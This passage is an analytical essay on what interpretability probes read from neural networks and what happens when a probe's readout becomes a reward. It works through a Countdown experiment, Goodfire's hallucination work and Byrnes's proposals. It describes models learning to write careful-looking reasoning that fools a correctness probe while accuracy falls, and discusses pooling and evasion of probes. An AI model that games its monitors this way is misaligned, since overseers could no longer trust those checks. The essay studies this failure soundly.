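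Another method replaces the activation with one from an input that differs only in the relevant property, such as a sentence with "she" in place of "he". This works for simple properties, but it assumes that the network represents the replacement input correctly, so it can't be the first step in testing for misrepresentation.

Even a well-targeted change to an activation can mislead, because it may push the activation outside its normal range and cause strange behaviour, or later layers may compensate and hide its effect. Harding accepts that the tests show only the degree to which a network represents something.

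### History and the choice of task

The tests don't take the network's training history into account. Harding stipulates the task instead of deriving it from training. A high value for a polite complainer is therefore an error if the task is predicting the next message, but correct if it is finding warmly worded chats. An accidental duplicate of the network would get the same results as the original, though it was never trained.

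Harding makes this choice deliberately. An engineer who wants to correct BERT's mistake about waltzes needs to know which activation to change, and the history of that activation makes no difference to the repair. But when a new reward replaces an old loss, people often dispute which task should set the standard. Someone who follows Shea would also have to consult the training records. Even those might not be enough because, as Harding notes, models go through several stages of training with different losses, and people also use them for tasks that no stage included.

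The tests also can't choose between properties that agree on every input, such as "satisfied" and "about to send thanks" in the example above.

### A correctness direction becomes a reward

An experiment with a small language model shows how Harding's criteria apply before and after a reward. In a Stanford course project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) studied a version of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion weights playing the Countdown numbers game. The model received three or four numbers and a target. It had to reason in writing, then give an arithmetic expression that used each number once and equalled the target. A simple program, the verifier, checked the answers.

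Yeung and Ramaswamy trained the model for 100 steps with the verifier's score as the reward, which raised its accuracy from 28.6% to 53.5% on a small test set. They then trained a linear probe to predict whether an answer would be right from the activation at the end of the written reasoning, just before the answer. On 406 new problems, the probe had an AUROC of 0.98. This is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen right attempt higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would give 0.5. Before the verifier training, a probe at the same point had an AUROC of 0.90. A larger model with 1.5 billion weights gave nearly the same result, 0.97.

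The direction therefore easily passes Harding's test for information. Using the probe to pick the best of the model's 16 attempts at each problem also raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%.

A further test used 490 attempts in which the model gave several answers to one problem, with the first right and the last wrong. A similar probe, trained at the points where answers begin, gave an average readout of 0.86 for the first answer and 0.15 for the last. Since both answers were to the same problem, the activations must have tracked the current answer and not just how easy the problem was.

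Yeung and Ramaswamy then trained the verifier-trained model further, with the readout at the end of the reasoning as the only reward. They still recorded the verifier's results but did not use them in training.

| Training step | Average readout | Accuracy according to the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 57% |
| 30 | 0.55 | 53% |
| 40 | 0.69 | 53% |
| 60 | 0.95 | 39% |
| 99 | 0.99 | 32% |

Accuracy fell by 25 percentage points while the average readout rose almost to its maximum. A second run started from the model as it was before the verifier training. The readout also reached 0.99 in that run, and the accuracy of the first answer fell from 29% to 7%.

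The models had learned to write text that the probe associated with right answers. In the second run, every attempt used at least three of seven features of careful-looking reasoning, such as numbered steps or the phrase "step by step", compared with 15% of attempts by the earlier, verifier-trained model. The correlation between these features and being right was 0.32 in the verifier-trained model and 0.03 in the rewarded model. When asked to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, the rewarded model answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which equals 84.

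After this training, the readout is no longer believable as a probability, because it averages 0.99 while only 32% of answers are right. Its loss must exceed 4 bits per attempt, compared with 0.9 bits for a constant guess of 32%. But the readout might still be slightly higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and a new probe might find the information elsewhere in the activations. Testing these possibilities would require AUROCs for the old probe and a new one, both measured after this training, and the published results include neither.

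If a probe gives a high readout for a wrong answer, the probe is certainly in error, but the network may not be misrepresenting its answer. To show that it is, a researcher would have to lower the value for the wrong attempts and find that the model then did better, perhaps because it rechecked its reasoning. If nothing improved, the later layers might not have been using a high value as a sign that the answer was right.

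Yeung and Ramaswamy prevented the collapse by keeping the verifier's score in the reward and multiplying the readout by it. A wrong answer could then receive a reward of at most 0.1, however high its readout. After 100 training steps, the model's first answer was right 61.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% for a model trained on the verifier's score alone. Yeung and Ramaswamy don't treat this small gain as significant.

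### Did the direction gain a causal role?

Yeung and Ramaswamy also tested whether the direction affected the model's answers. At the end of the reasoning, they pushed the activation along the direction, let the model continue, and compared the results with those from pushes of the same size in a random direction. They ran this test before and after the readout was used as the reward.

| Strength of push | Before: probe direction | Before: random direction | After: probe direction | After: random direction |
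|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56.7% | 63.9% | 25.3% | 21.1% |
| 1 | 59.8% | 57.7% | 25.3% | 17.0% |
| 2 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 17.5% | 22.7% |

With no push, accuracy fell from 57.7% before the reward to 23.7% after it. Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that the direction had no causal effect at first and gained one through training. Their main evidence is that the difference at strength 1 rose from +0.02 before the reward to +0.08 afterwards.

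The numbers are too small to support this. The standard error of a difference between two accuracies, p₁ and p₂, with n attempts in each arm, is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

The first test had 97 attempts per arm, which gives a standard error of 7 percentage points. It could easily have missed an increase or decrease of 10 points, so the null result doesn't show that the direction had no effect.

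For the second test, Yeung and Ramaswamy don't state the number of attempts. The percentages all match whole numbers out of 194, which is twice 97, and some don't match any whole number out of 97. With 194 independent attempts per arm, the standard error is 0.041, so the effect of +0.083 is two standard errors from zero. This would be borderline evidence even if it weren't the largest of three results. If the 194 attempts were two for each of 97 problems, they wouldn't be fully independent. The standard error could then be as high as 0.058, which would put the effect only 1.4 standard errors from zero.

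The claim that training changed the direction's role depends on a difference of 0.062 between the two tests, which is smaller than its standard error of about 0.08. Most of the later effect comes from the random push, which lowered accuracy from 23.7% to 17.0%, while the push along the probe's direction raised accuracy by only 1.6 points.

A test with a control direction is also inconclusive. Yeung and Ramaswamy took another direction that predicted correctness (AUROC 0.70) and was almost at right angles to the rewarded one (cosine 0.038). Pushing along it in the rewarded model changed accuracy by −0.015 compared with a random push. They infer that only the rewarded direction had become causal, but the two directions' effects differ by 0.098, with a standard error of about 0.06. In addition, a random push of strength 1 gave an accuracy of 25.8% in the control test and 17.0% in the main test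 of the same model. That difference is larger than the effect the experiment was meant to detect.

With about 850 independent attempts per arm, a change of 0.062 would be twice its standard error. The steering experiments cost about $15 in computing, so a test of that size should be affordable.

Harding's test for use relies on ablation, which makes the readout uncertain. This experiment instead pushed the readout towards "right" on every attempt, including those that were about to go wrong, so even a clear result would not have met Harding's test. A model could use the information that its answer is probably wrong to keep searching, and a push towards "right" might still not improve its arithmetic. The experiment also used a single linear probe, although Yeung and Ramaswamy themselves think that information about correctness is spread over many directions.

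The reward also probably didn't select the direction for an effect on the answer. The readout came from the end of the reasoning, so nothing the model wrote afterwards could change it. The training algorithm treated each readout as a fixed score and made higher-scoring text more likely, without calculating how to change the weights so that the same text would get a higher readout. On a teleosemantic account, any new effect on the answer would probably be a side effect of learning to write differently.

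### Goodfire's frozen copy

Rewarding a model based on a probe's readout doesn't always make it worse at the task. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire used probes to train Google's 12-billion-weight model Gemma-3-12B-IT to make fewer false claims.

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, first checked Gemma's claims with web searches, and its verdicts served as labels for four probes. One probe locates factual claims in Gemma's writing, and a second flags those that are probably false. Gemma then has to keep, retract or correct each flagged claim. The other two probes grade the retractions and corrections. Their readouts, multiplied by scores for legibility and for staying on topic, provide the reward.

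During training, Prasad and colleagues ran the learning model's text through a copy of the original Gemma, whose weights stayed fixed, and the two grading probes read only the copy's activations. Yeung and Ramaswamy also used a copy, but they replaced it with the latest version of the model each round, so changes to the weights could alter later readouts.

A permanently frozen copy prevents the model from earning reward by changing how it represents the same text, but it can't prevent the model from writing text that misleads the probe. The Countdown models did this by writing reasoning that looked careful, so freezing the copy might not have helped. The Goodfire experiment also used a much larger model, more elaborate probes and additional scores in the reward, so we can't attribute its better outcome to the frozen copy alone.

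The headline result is a 58% fall in hallucinations, which are false claims that the model presents as fact. This figure is for the whole system, with the monitoring probes running and the grading probes choosing among 32 possible repairs for each flagged claim. Starting from 100 false claims, the reduction breaks down as follows:

- 10 disappear because the trained model makes fewer false claims in the first place.
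- 35 disappear because the system inserts repairs into the text as the model writes, which makes the rest of the text more accurate.
- 13 disappear because the repairs deal with the false claims themselves.

Without inserted repairs, the trained model produces 10% fewer hallucinations than the original. It makes almost as many factual claims per response (63.4, compared with 63.6), so the reduction doesn't come from saying less. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a blog post about the experiment, acknowledges that inserting repairs also helps without the training, reducing the original model's hallucinations by about 25%.

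Prasad and colleagues tested whether the grading probes still worked on the trained model by using them to choose the best of 32 repairs, once with the original model's activations and once with the trained model's. The rates of successful corrections and retractions were almost the same in both cases. This suggests that the probes still rank repairs in much the same way after training, although the comparison covers only one training run.

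The monitoring probes, whose readouts were not part of the reward, also ran on the trained model's activations. In text with inserted repairs, 85% of the claims they flagged were false, and they caught 56% of all the false claims. The flagging probe had an AUROC of 0.94 in earlier tests, but in those tests Gemini had already marked out the claims. The figures therefore can't show whether training made the monitoring less accurate.

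Goodfire concludes that changing behaviour "turns out to be far easier than changing representations". The experiment didn't really compare the two, because using a frozen copy meant that training gave the model no incentive to change its representations. In the paper, Prasad and colleagues more cautiously say that further training might still teach the model to evade the probes.

The successful transfer is evidence of information, in Harding's sense, but not of use. The trained model may carry the same information about whether a repair is good without relying on it when writing one. Testing for use would require ablating the information in the trained model and checking whether its repairs got worse.

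## Rewarding a readout: four outcomes and what each account says of them

Some proposals for making AI safe would attach a reward to one of the AI's own concepts. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suggested this in 2023 and discusses it again in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. Byrnes imagines a future AI that works somewhat like a brain, in which one part forms thoughts and plans and another scores them. Developers would let the AI learn about the world until it had the concept of human flourishing. They would then find the activations that carry this concept and edit the scoring part so that thoughts involving them scored very highly. The hope is that the AI would then prefer plans in which people flourish. In Byrnes's simplified model, the score is a weighted sum over the parts of a thought, so it is a readout of the AI's activations.

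### Valuing the moon

An obvious worry is that the AI would cheat by changing the concept. It might make itself believe that everyone was flourishing already, or that "human flourishing" was another name for hydrogen. Byrnes answers with a comparison. Suppose someone you admire enormously convinces you that the moon is wonderful. You might gaze at it more often, collect moon-themed trading cards, and oppose a supervillain who planned to blow it up. You wouldn't deal with the villain by making yourself believe that "the moon" was a paper disc on your ceiling. The argument goes like this:

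1. An AI evaluates a plan to change its own concepts before carrying it out, as it would any other plan.
2. It evaluates the plan using the concepts and values it has now.
3. By its present concept, a paper disc is not the moon, so the plan would leave the moon unprotected.
4. The plan therefore scores badly, and the AI rejects it.

The third step only works if the concept excludes paper discs. The correlational account gives little help, because a good enough disc would activate the concept too, and the concept would then mean "moon or disc" (the disjunction problem). Conceptual-role semantics does better, because your concept of the moon is connected with astronauts and great distances, which don't fit something you cut out with scissors. The argument doesn't seem to need history, since a Swampman who loved the moon would reject the plan for the same reason. So Byrnes's reply assumes something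 close to conceptual-role semantics.

One commenter objected that people fall for the paper disc all the time. The point of bodybuilding is supposedly a muscular body, but some people inject synthol, which only makes them look muscular. The commenter also argued that if you can't tell a real smile from a pained one, all you can care about in practice is the shape of people's lips. Byrnes replied that people can care about creatures too far away for anyone to perceive, and that someone who just wants enormous arms makes no mistake by using synthol.

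This is partly a disagreement about content. The commenter ties a concept to what its owner can tell apart, which is close to the correlational account. Philosophers would mostly side with Byrnes, since people who can't tell an elm from a beech can still think about elms. But their thoughts are about elms because of the outer factor, the link with the world, whereas an AI's choices depend on the inner factor. The duplicates on Earth and Twin Earth both jump into the pool, whatever liquid is in it. Likewise, an AI could have a concept that refers to flourishing and still fill the world with smiles, if thoughts about smiles activate the concept strongly enough. The trading cards are a mild case of this. Nobody mistakes them for the moon, but they gain value because thoughts about them include the moon.

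Byrnes's argument also covers only the changes that an AI plans. The customer network doesn't plan its gradient updates or evaluate them before the training program applies them. Even if a moon-lover wouldn't choose to change its own concept, the satisfaction direction has no such protection from changes caused by the reward.

### The reward in the customer network

Suppose the company now lets the customer network write the support agent's replies. After each message from a customer, a fixed probe reads the value along the satisfaction direction, and this readout is the reward. A high value is 1, a low value is −1, and the probe classifies anything above 0 as "satisfied". Half of the customers are satisfied at first, so the average readout starts at 0. The company also keeps training the network with the old loss for predicting the customer's next message. The average readout could rise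 in at least four ways.

### More customers are satisfied

In the best case, the network learns to write better replies, and 90% of customers end up satisfied. The direction still has a high value for 90% of satisfied customers and 10% of dissatisfied ones. The share of high values is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the average readout is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64.

Write H(p) for the entropy of a yes-or-no property that holds with probability p. Since mutual information is symmetric, we can calculate it from the uncertainty about the value:

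I = H(0.82) − H(0.9) = 0.680 − 0.469 = 0.211 bits

This is down from 0.531 bits, but the drop comes from better service, which is an odd reason to think that the direction has lost its meaning, as it was with the more punctual deliveries. A correlational theorist can avoid that conclusion by requiring only that a high value make satisfaction more probable. It still does, raising the probability from 0.9 to about 0.988 (0.81/0.82).

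The other accounts have no difficulty with this case. The direction keeps its causal role and the old loss still maintains it, so it still means "satisfied" if it ever did, and the network still has the concept. The readout is still right for 90% of customers, but a program that always printed "satisfied" would now do equally well.

### Every value rises by the same amount

The reward can also rise without any change in the service. Suppose training adds 3 to every value along the direction, so 1 becomes 4 and −1 becomes 2. The next-message loss would rise if the later layers stayed the same, but they can compensate by subtracting 3. With a connection of weight 2.2, the score for a message of thanks after a high value is 2.2 × 4 − 6.6 = 2.2, as before.

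The average readout is now 3. Half of the customers are still dissatisfied, and the direction still carries 0.531 bits about which ones, because adding a constant doesn't make the two values any harder to tell apart. But both values are now above 0, so the old probe classifies every customer as satisfied and is right half the time. Moving its cut-off from 0 to 3 would restore its accuracy to 90%.

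On the correlational account, the answer depends on what counts as the vehicle. "A value above 0" now occurs in every chat and so carries no information, while "the higher of the two values" carries as much as before. The correlations give no reason to prefer one vehicle to the other, but the later layers do, because they now respond to whether the value is above or below 3. Conceptual-role semantics and teleosemantics therefore both imply that the direction still means "satisfied", with 4 now playing the role that 1 did and 2 the role that −1 did.

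In this case the direction has kept its content and the network has kept its concept, but the readout has stopped working, so the manager's three questions have different answers. In the rotated network, by contrast, the old direction took on new content.

The adjustment in the later layers matters a good deal. Without it, a low value would give a score of 2.2 × 2 = 4.4, and the network would predict thanks from a dissatisfied customer with a probability of 0.988. The direction would carry just as many bits and the probe would give the same output, but the network itself would treat dissatisfied customers as satisfied ones.

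### Satisfaction moves to another direction

Suppose instead that training fixes the value along the old direction at 3 for every customer, while another direction comes to separate satisfied from dissatisfied customers with 90% accuracy. The average readout is again 3, and the old probe again classifies every customer as satisfied. A new cut-off won't help this time, because a value that never varies has zero entropy and so can't carry information about anything.

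On the correlational account, the old direction has no content left, and the new one carries the 0.531 bits. The causal-role account gives nearly the same answer, but the old connection of weight 2.2 may still be there, with a constant of −6.6 cancelling its effect. If so, a researcher who changed the value by hand from 3 to −1 would lower the score for thanks by 8.8, and the network would predict a refund demand even from a delighted customer. This would look like excellent evidence that the direction means "satisfied", although no chat ever changes its value. Because a causal role includes what would happen in other circumstances, the old direction would still have the output side of its role, but not the input side.

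Teleosemantics' answer depends on how much past selection counts. If all of it counts, the old direction, like the damaged pineal gland, keeps its function. That function is to mark satisfied customers, so the direction misrepresents every dissatisfied one. On a modern-history theory, which counts only recent selection, the old direction is vestigial because the next-message loss now maintains the new direction instead. The modern-history verdict seems better here, because the network no longer relies on the old direction to tell customers apart. We should therefore tell the manager that the old direction has lost its content, that the network still has the concept of a satisfied customer, and that the old readout is useless.

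### The direction follows politeness

In the last case, the direction comes to track politeness, meaning here set phrases such as "please" and "kind regards" (not the warm thanks that misled the network before). The network's replies now use these phrases constantly, and customers use them in return. The weights leading into the direction have also changed, so politeness raises the value whatever the customer's mood. The value is high for 90% of polite customers and 10% of the others. If 90% of customers are now polite, 82% of values are high and the average readout is 0.64, the same as when 90% of customers were satisfied.

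To find out what the direction tracks, the engineers collect 1,000 chats in which people wrote the agent's replies. Half the customers are satisfied, half are polite, and 80% are either both or neither. For simplicity, suppose that satisfaction makes no difference to the value among polite customers or among impolite ones.

| Customers | Number | High values |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied and polite | 400 | 360 |
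| Satisfied, not polite | 100 | 10 |
| Dissatisfied but polite | 100 | 90 |
| Dissatisfied, not polite | 400 | 40 |

The value is high for 370 of the 500 satisfied customers and 130 of the 500 dissatisfied ones, so it is right about satisfaction 74% of the time. The information it carries is

about politeness: 1 − H(0.9) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits

about satisfaction: 1 − H(0.74) = 1 − 0.827 = 0.173 bits

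Correlation therefore favours "polite" over "satisfied", though by the same reasoning it would favour the exact wording over both. On the causal-role and training-history accounts, the meaning depends on what the later layers do with the value. Suppose they have learned to use it to predict polite sign-offs, and this lowers the next-message loss. Then the direction plays the role of a politeness concept, training maintains it in that role, and on all three accounts it no longer means "satisfied".

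Suppose the later layers still treat a high value as a sign that a refund demand is unlikely. The direction would then respond to one thing and guide predictions about another, and conceptual-role semantics has no rule for choosing between them. Teleosemantics still implies that the direction means "satisfied", since the connection to refund demands helps the network only when the customer is satisfied. On this account, the direction is wrong about 26% of the test customers. The reward did not select the direction to mean "polite" either, since it favors a high value whoever the customer is.

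The engineers can't tell from the figures for this direction whether the network still has the concept of a satisfied customer somewhere else. They would need to train a new probe and then check, by ablation, that the network uses what the probe finds.

### What the measurements can tell apart

| Outcome | Average readout | Accuracy of the old probe | Information about satisfaction | Does the direction still mean "satisfied"? | Does the network still have the concept? |
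|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More customers are satisfied | 0.64 | 90% | 0.211 bits | Yes | Yes |
| Every value rises | 3 | 50% | 0.531 bits | Yes | Yes |
| Satisfaction moves elsewhere | 3 | 50% | 0 bits | No, unless all past selection counts | Yes, in the new direction |
| The direction follows politeness | 0.64 | 74% | 0.173 bits | No, if the later layers use it for politeness | Needs further tests |

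The average readout is 0.64 in both the best outcome and the switch to politeness, so the reward can't be used to tell them apart. Information about satisfaction is hardly more useful. In the first network, the customers changed and the direction kept its meaning, while in the second the direction itself changed. But the information fell from 0.531 bits to similar values, 0.211 in the first and 0.173 in the second, so an engineer who saw only these figures might conclude that much the same thing had happened to both.

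A fixed set of test chats separates these two cases. If half of the customers in the set are satisfied, the network that gives better service would score 0.531 bits again, because its direction responds to each kind of customer as before. The politeness direction would stay at 0.173 bits. The other two cases are easier to separate and don't require labels. If every value has risen, the readouts still cluster around 4 and 2, but if satisfaction has moved elsewhere, every readout is 3.

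### A game between a sender and a receiver

A model of communication that the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969, the signalling game, helps to explain why training would stop a direction from carrying information that the company wants. A sender sees the state of the world but can only send signals, and a receiver who sees only those signals chooses an act. *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* sets out the basic version, in which both players get a payoff of 1 if the act is right for the state and 0 otherwise, and the signals have no built-in meaning.

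Lewis's players were rational and understood each other's situation. The philosopher Brian Skyrms later replaced rational choice with natural selection or simple learning, as Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao describe in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (2017). The players then don't need to understand anything, so they can be parts of a single system. *Communication and Representation* (2020) extends the model to signalling inside organisms, and the model seems to fit a network's early and later layers at least as well.

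In the company's version, the sender is the part of the network that sets the value along the direction, and the signals are "high" and "low". The receiver is at first a clerk, who either closes the customer's case or phones to put things right. The clerk gets 1 point for doing what suits the customer. The sender gets 1 point whenever the clerk closes a case, plus a bonus of λ points whenever the clerk does what suits the customer.

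| Customer | Clerk closes the case | Clerk phones |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | Sender 1 + λ, clerk 1 | Sender 0, clerk 0 |
| Dissatisfied | Sender 1, clerk 0 | Sender λ, clerk 1 |

Suppose first that there is no bonus, so λ is 0. If the clerk is more likely to close a case after "high" than after "low", the sender does best by sending "high" for everyone, and the signal carries no information. If the clerk is equally likely to close a case after either signal, the signal has no effect on what the clerk does. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on by changing only their own. So at every Nash equilibrium of this game, the clerk's acts carry zero bits of information about the customers.

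For a dissatisfied customer, the sender gets 1 if the clerk closes the case and λ if the clerk phones. If λ is below 1, the sender always does better when the clerk closes the case, so a small bonus doesn't help. If λ is above 1, the sender does better when the clerk phones dissatisfied customers, and honest signalling becomes an equilibrium.

Even then it isn't the only one. If the sender sends "high" for everyone, the clerk gains nothing by listening, and if the clerk closes every case, the sender gains nothing by being informative. Game theorists call this pooling, because the sender uses the same signal for different states. Shea and colleagues note that evolving populations often pool when one state is much more common than the other, since acting as if the common state holds works well enough.

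The company's success could have this effect. When 90% of customers are satisfied, a clerk who closes every case is right 90% of the time, and so is one who follows the direction. If 99% are satisfied, even a low value usually comes from a satisfied customer, so the clerk is right more often by ignoring the direction. The clerk would still have a reason to use it if losing an unhappy customer cost much more than an unnecessary phone call.

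### Common interest

The extent to which the two players want the same acts seems to matter a great deal. In *Communication and Common Interest*, Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013) measured this by comparing how the players rank the possible acts in each state. Their measure, C, is 1 if the rankings always agree and 0 if they are always reversed. For each of the ten possible values of C in games with three states, three signals and three acts, they generated 1,500 games with random payoffs and searched each game for an equilibrium in which the receiver's acts carried some information about the state.

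The proportion of games with such an equilibrium rose steadily with C, but it was slightly above zero even when C was 0. In one game built to show how this could happen, the acts carried 0.67 of a possible 1.58 bits, although the players' rankings were opposed in every state. The sender's signals were ambiguous, so the receiver couldn't exploit them without risking a very bad result in some other state.

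An equilibrium may exist without any learning process reaching it, so Martínez and Godfrey-Smith (2015), in *Common Interest and Signaling Games*, simulated populations of senders and receivers in which successful strategies spread. They ran each game from 1,000 random starting points, for 15 million simulations in all. Communication was by far the most likely result when C was 1, and it evolved in very few simulations when C was 0. The only games with full common interest in which it never evolved were those where the same act was best in every state, so there was nothing worth communicating.

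In the clerk's game, C is 0.5, halfway to full agreement, when λ is below 1, because the players agree about satisfied customers and disagree about dissatisfied ones. Yet no information gets through, because the sender wants the case closed whoever the customer is. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez used a separate measure, "contingency of payoff", for how much the sender's preferences vary. In their larger games, a sender with nearly fixed preferences could sometimes reach a compromise with the receiver, but the clerk's game has only two acts, so there is no intermediate act to agree on.

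The company's reward for accuracy may therefore achieve nothing unless it is large enough to change which value earns the most reward when the customer is dissatisfied.

### Whether a constant signal is a lie

A network whose readout is always high is lying to the probe only if the readout has a false content. Shea and colleagues use signalling games to say when a signal has a false content, and they distinguish two kinds of content. A signal's informational content is the probability of each state given the signal. Its functional content is the state, or states, that explain why the players keep using the signal as they do. A state counts if, when the receiver acts on the signal in that state, both players do better than they would on average without any signals.

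Suppose the early and later layers of the original network both get 1 when the later layers treat a customer correctly, and 0 otherwise. The standard model assumes that the sender observes the state without error, but here the early layers, which act as the sender, must be allowed some errors. Without signals, both would average 0.5. After a high value, they get 1 if the customer is satisfied and 0 if not, so the functional content of a high value is simply "satisfied". Its informational content is a 0.9 probability of "satisfied" and 0.1 of "dissatisfied". Functional content therefore makes a high value for a polite complainer false, which informational content alone could never do.

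Shea and colleagues apply the same idea to animals. In one of their examples, females want to mate only with high-quality males, but low-quality males sometimes send the same signal and make up half of those who send it. The signal still means "high quality" because only matings with high-quality males benefit both sides, so it is false when a low-quality male sends it.

A signal sent in every state, however, changes no probabilities, and the receiver does nothing special in response to it, so it has neither kind of content and can't be false. On this view, a network that raised the value for a few unhappy customers might be misrepresenting them, but if it raised the value for everybody, the value would eventually have no content.

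The boundary between lying and withholding is controversial. Skyrms counts some cases as deception when a sender uses the same signal for two states for its own benefit. Shea and colleagues consider this withholding, since the signal truthfully rules out a third state. Martínez argues in *Deception as Cooperation* that Skyrms's theory would count even some perfectly cooperative signalling as deceptive.

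### A receiver that never learns

The clerk is a poor model of the probe in one important respect, because a clerk who gets the same signal about every customer can learn to ignore it, and the sender then gains nothing from sending it. The probe's formula is fixed, so it rewards a high value in the same way throughout training, however little the value comes to mean. Pooling therefore earns more reward from a probe than from a receiver who adapts. This may be why the readout of the models playing the Countdown numbers game reached 0.99 while most of their answers were wrong.

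The later layers are also a receiver, and unlike the probe, they adapt. Training adjusts them along with the early layers, and the next-message loss rewards both for the same thing, so the two have complete common interest. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez remark that signalling inside a body, for example by hormones, is mostly not puzzling for this reason. The early layers thus have two receivers with different rewards. The probe rewards a high value along one fixed direction, while the later layers can learn to read satisfaction from any direction. The early layers can earn both rewards by encoding satisfaction along another direction and keeping the old value permanently high. If the company dropped the next-message loss, nothing would reward keeping the information anywhere, though it might persist for a long time because nothing removed it.

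A commenter on *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, a 2026 post by Byrnes, suggests recalculating the probe throughout training from labelled examples of honest and dishonest outputs, so that it follows the representation as it changes. In the customer network, this would correct for a uniform rise in values and for a move to another direction. But a sender that gains only from the verdict "satisfied" would still gain by making the two kinds of customer hard to tell apart, and the commenter accepts that a network might encode the difference in a form that a linear probe can't read.

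### Keeping the reward away from the concept

Byrnes's post proposes to change the payoffs instead. In the brain-like AI that Byrnes envisages, beliefs and desires are in separate parts and learn separately. Beliefs change to predict what happens, and desires change to predict reward. A probe could then read the beliefs and help to set the reward, but the reward would adjust only the desires, so "the loop doesn't close". In the signalling game, this means the sender gains nothing from the probe's output and has no incentive to distort the signal.

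This would remove the direct pressure towards a uniform rise or a move to another direction. It wouldn't stop the AI from behaving in ways that the probe misreads, as Byrnes acknowledges in a later note on the post. Suppose an AI could deceive people in one way that sets off a probe for deception and in another way that doesn't. The reward wouldn't create the second way, but if the AI hit on it by chance, the reward would make it more common. A customer network with this design might learn to coax warm thanks out of unhappy customers, in which case the direction would still mean "satisfied" but would be wrong increasingly often.

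Present language models have no such division, and Byrnes thinks rewarding them with a probe in the straightforward way is almost certainly a very bad idea. The company could crudely imitate the design by freezing every weight up to the layer the probe reads, but the frozen layers then couldn't learn about new products or new ways of complaining. Byrnes thinks a powerful AI must keep learning about the world, so its beliefs would have to keep changing even though the reward didn't change them.

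That brings back the problem of holism. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes is more pessimistic about attaching value to "human flourishing" than he was in 2023, because such a concept is a loose bundle of associations that shift as the AI learns. New situations can also bring the associations into conflict. If someone is unhappy in a strict religion, for instance, talking them out of their faith might fit some of what we associate with flourishing and clash with the rest. People settle such cases by consulting their own moral reactions. Byrnes suspects that this makes the concept seem more stable than it is, since "flourishing" is partly just a word for whatever strikes us as good. An AI without those reactions would have to extend the concept to new cases in some other way, and it would then value whatever the extended concept covered.
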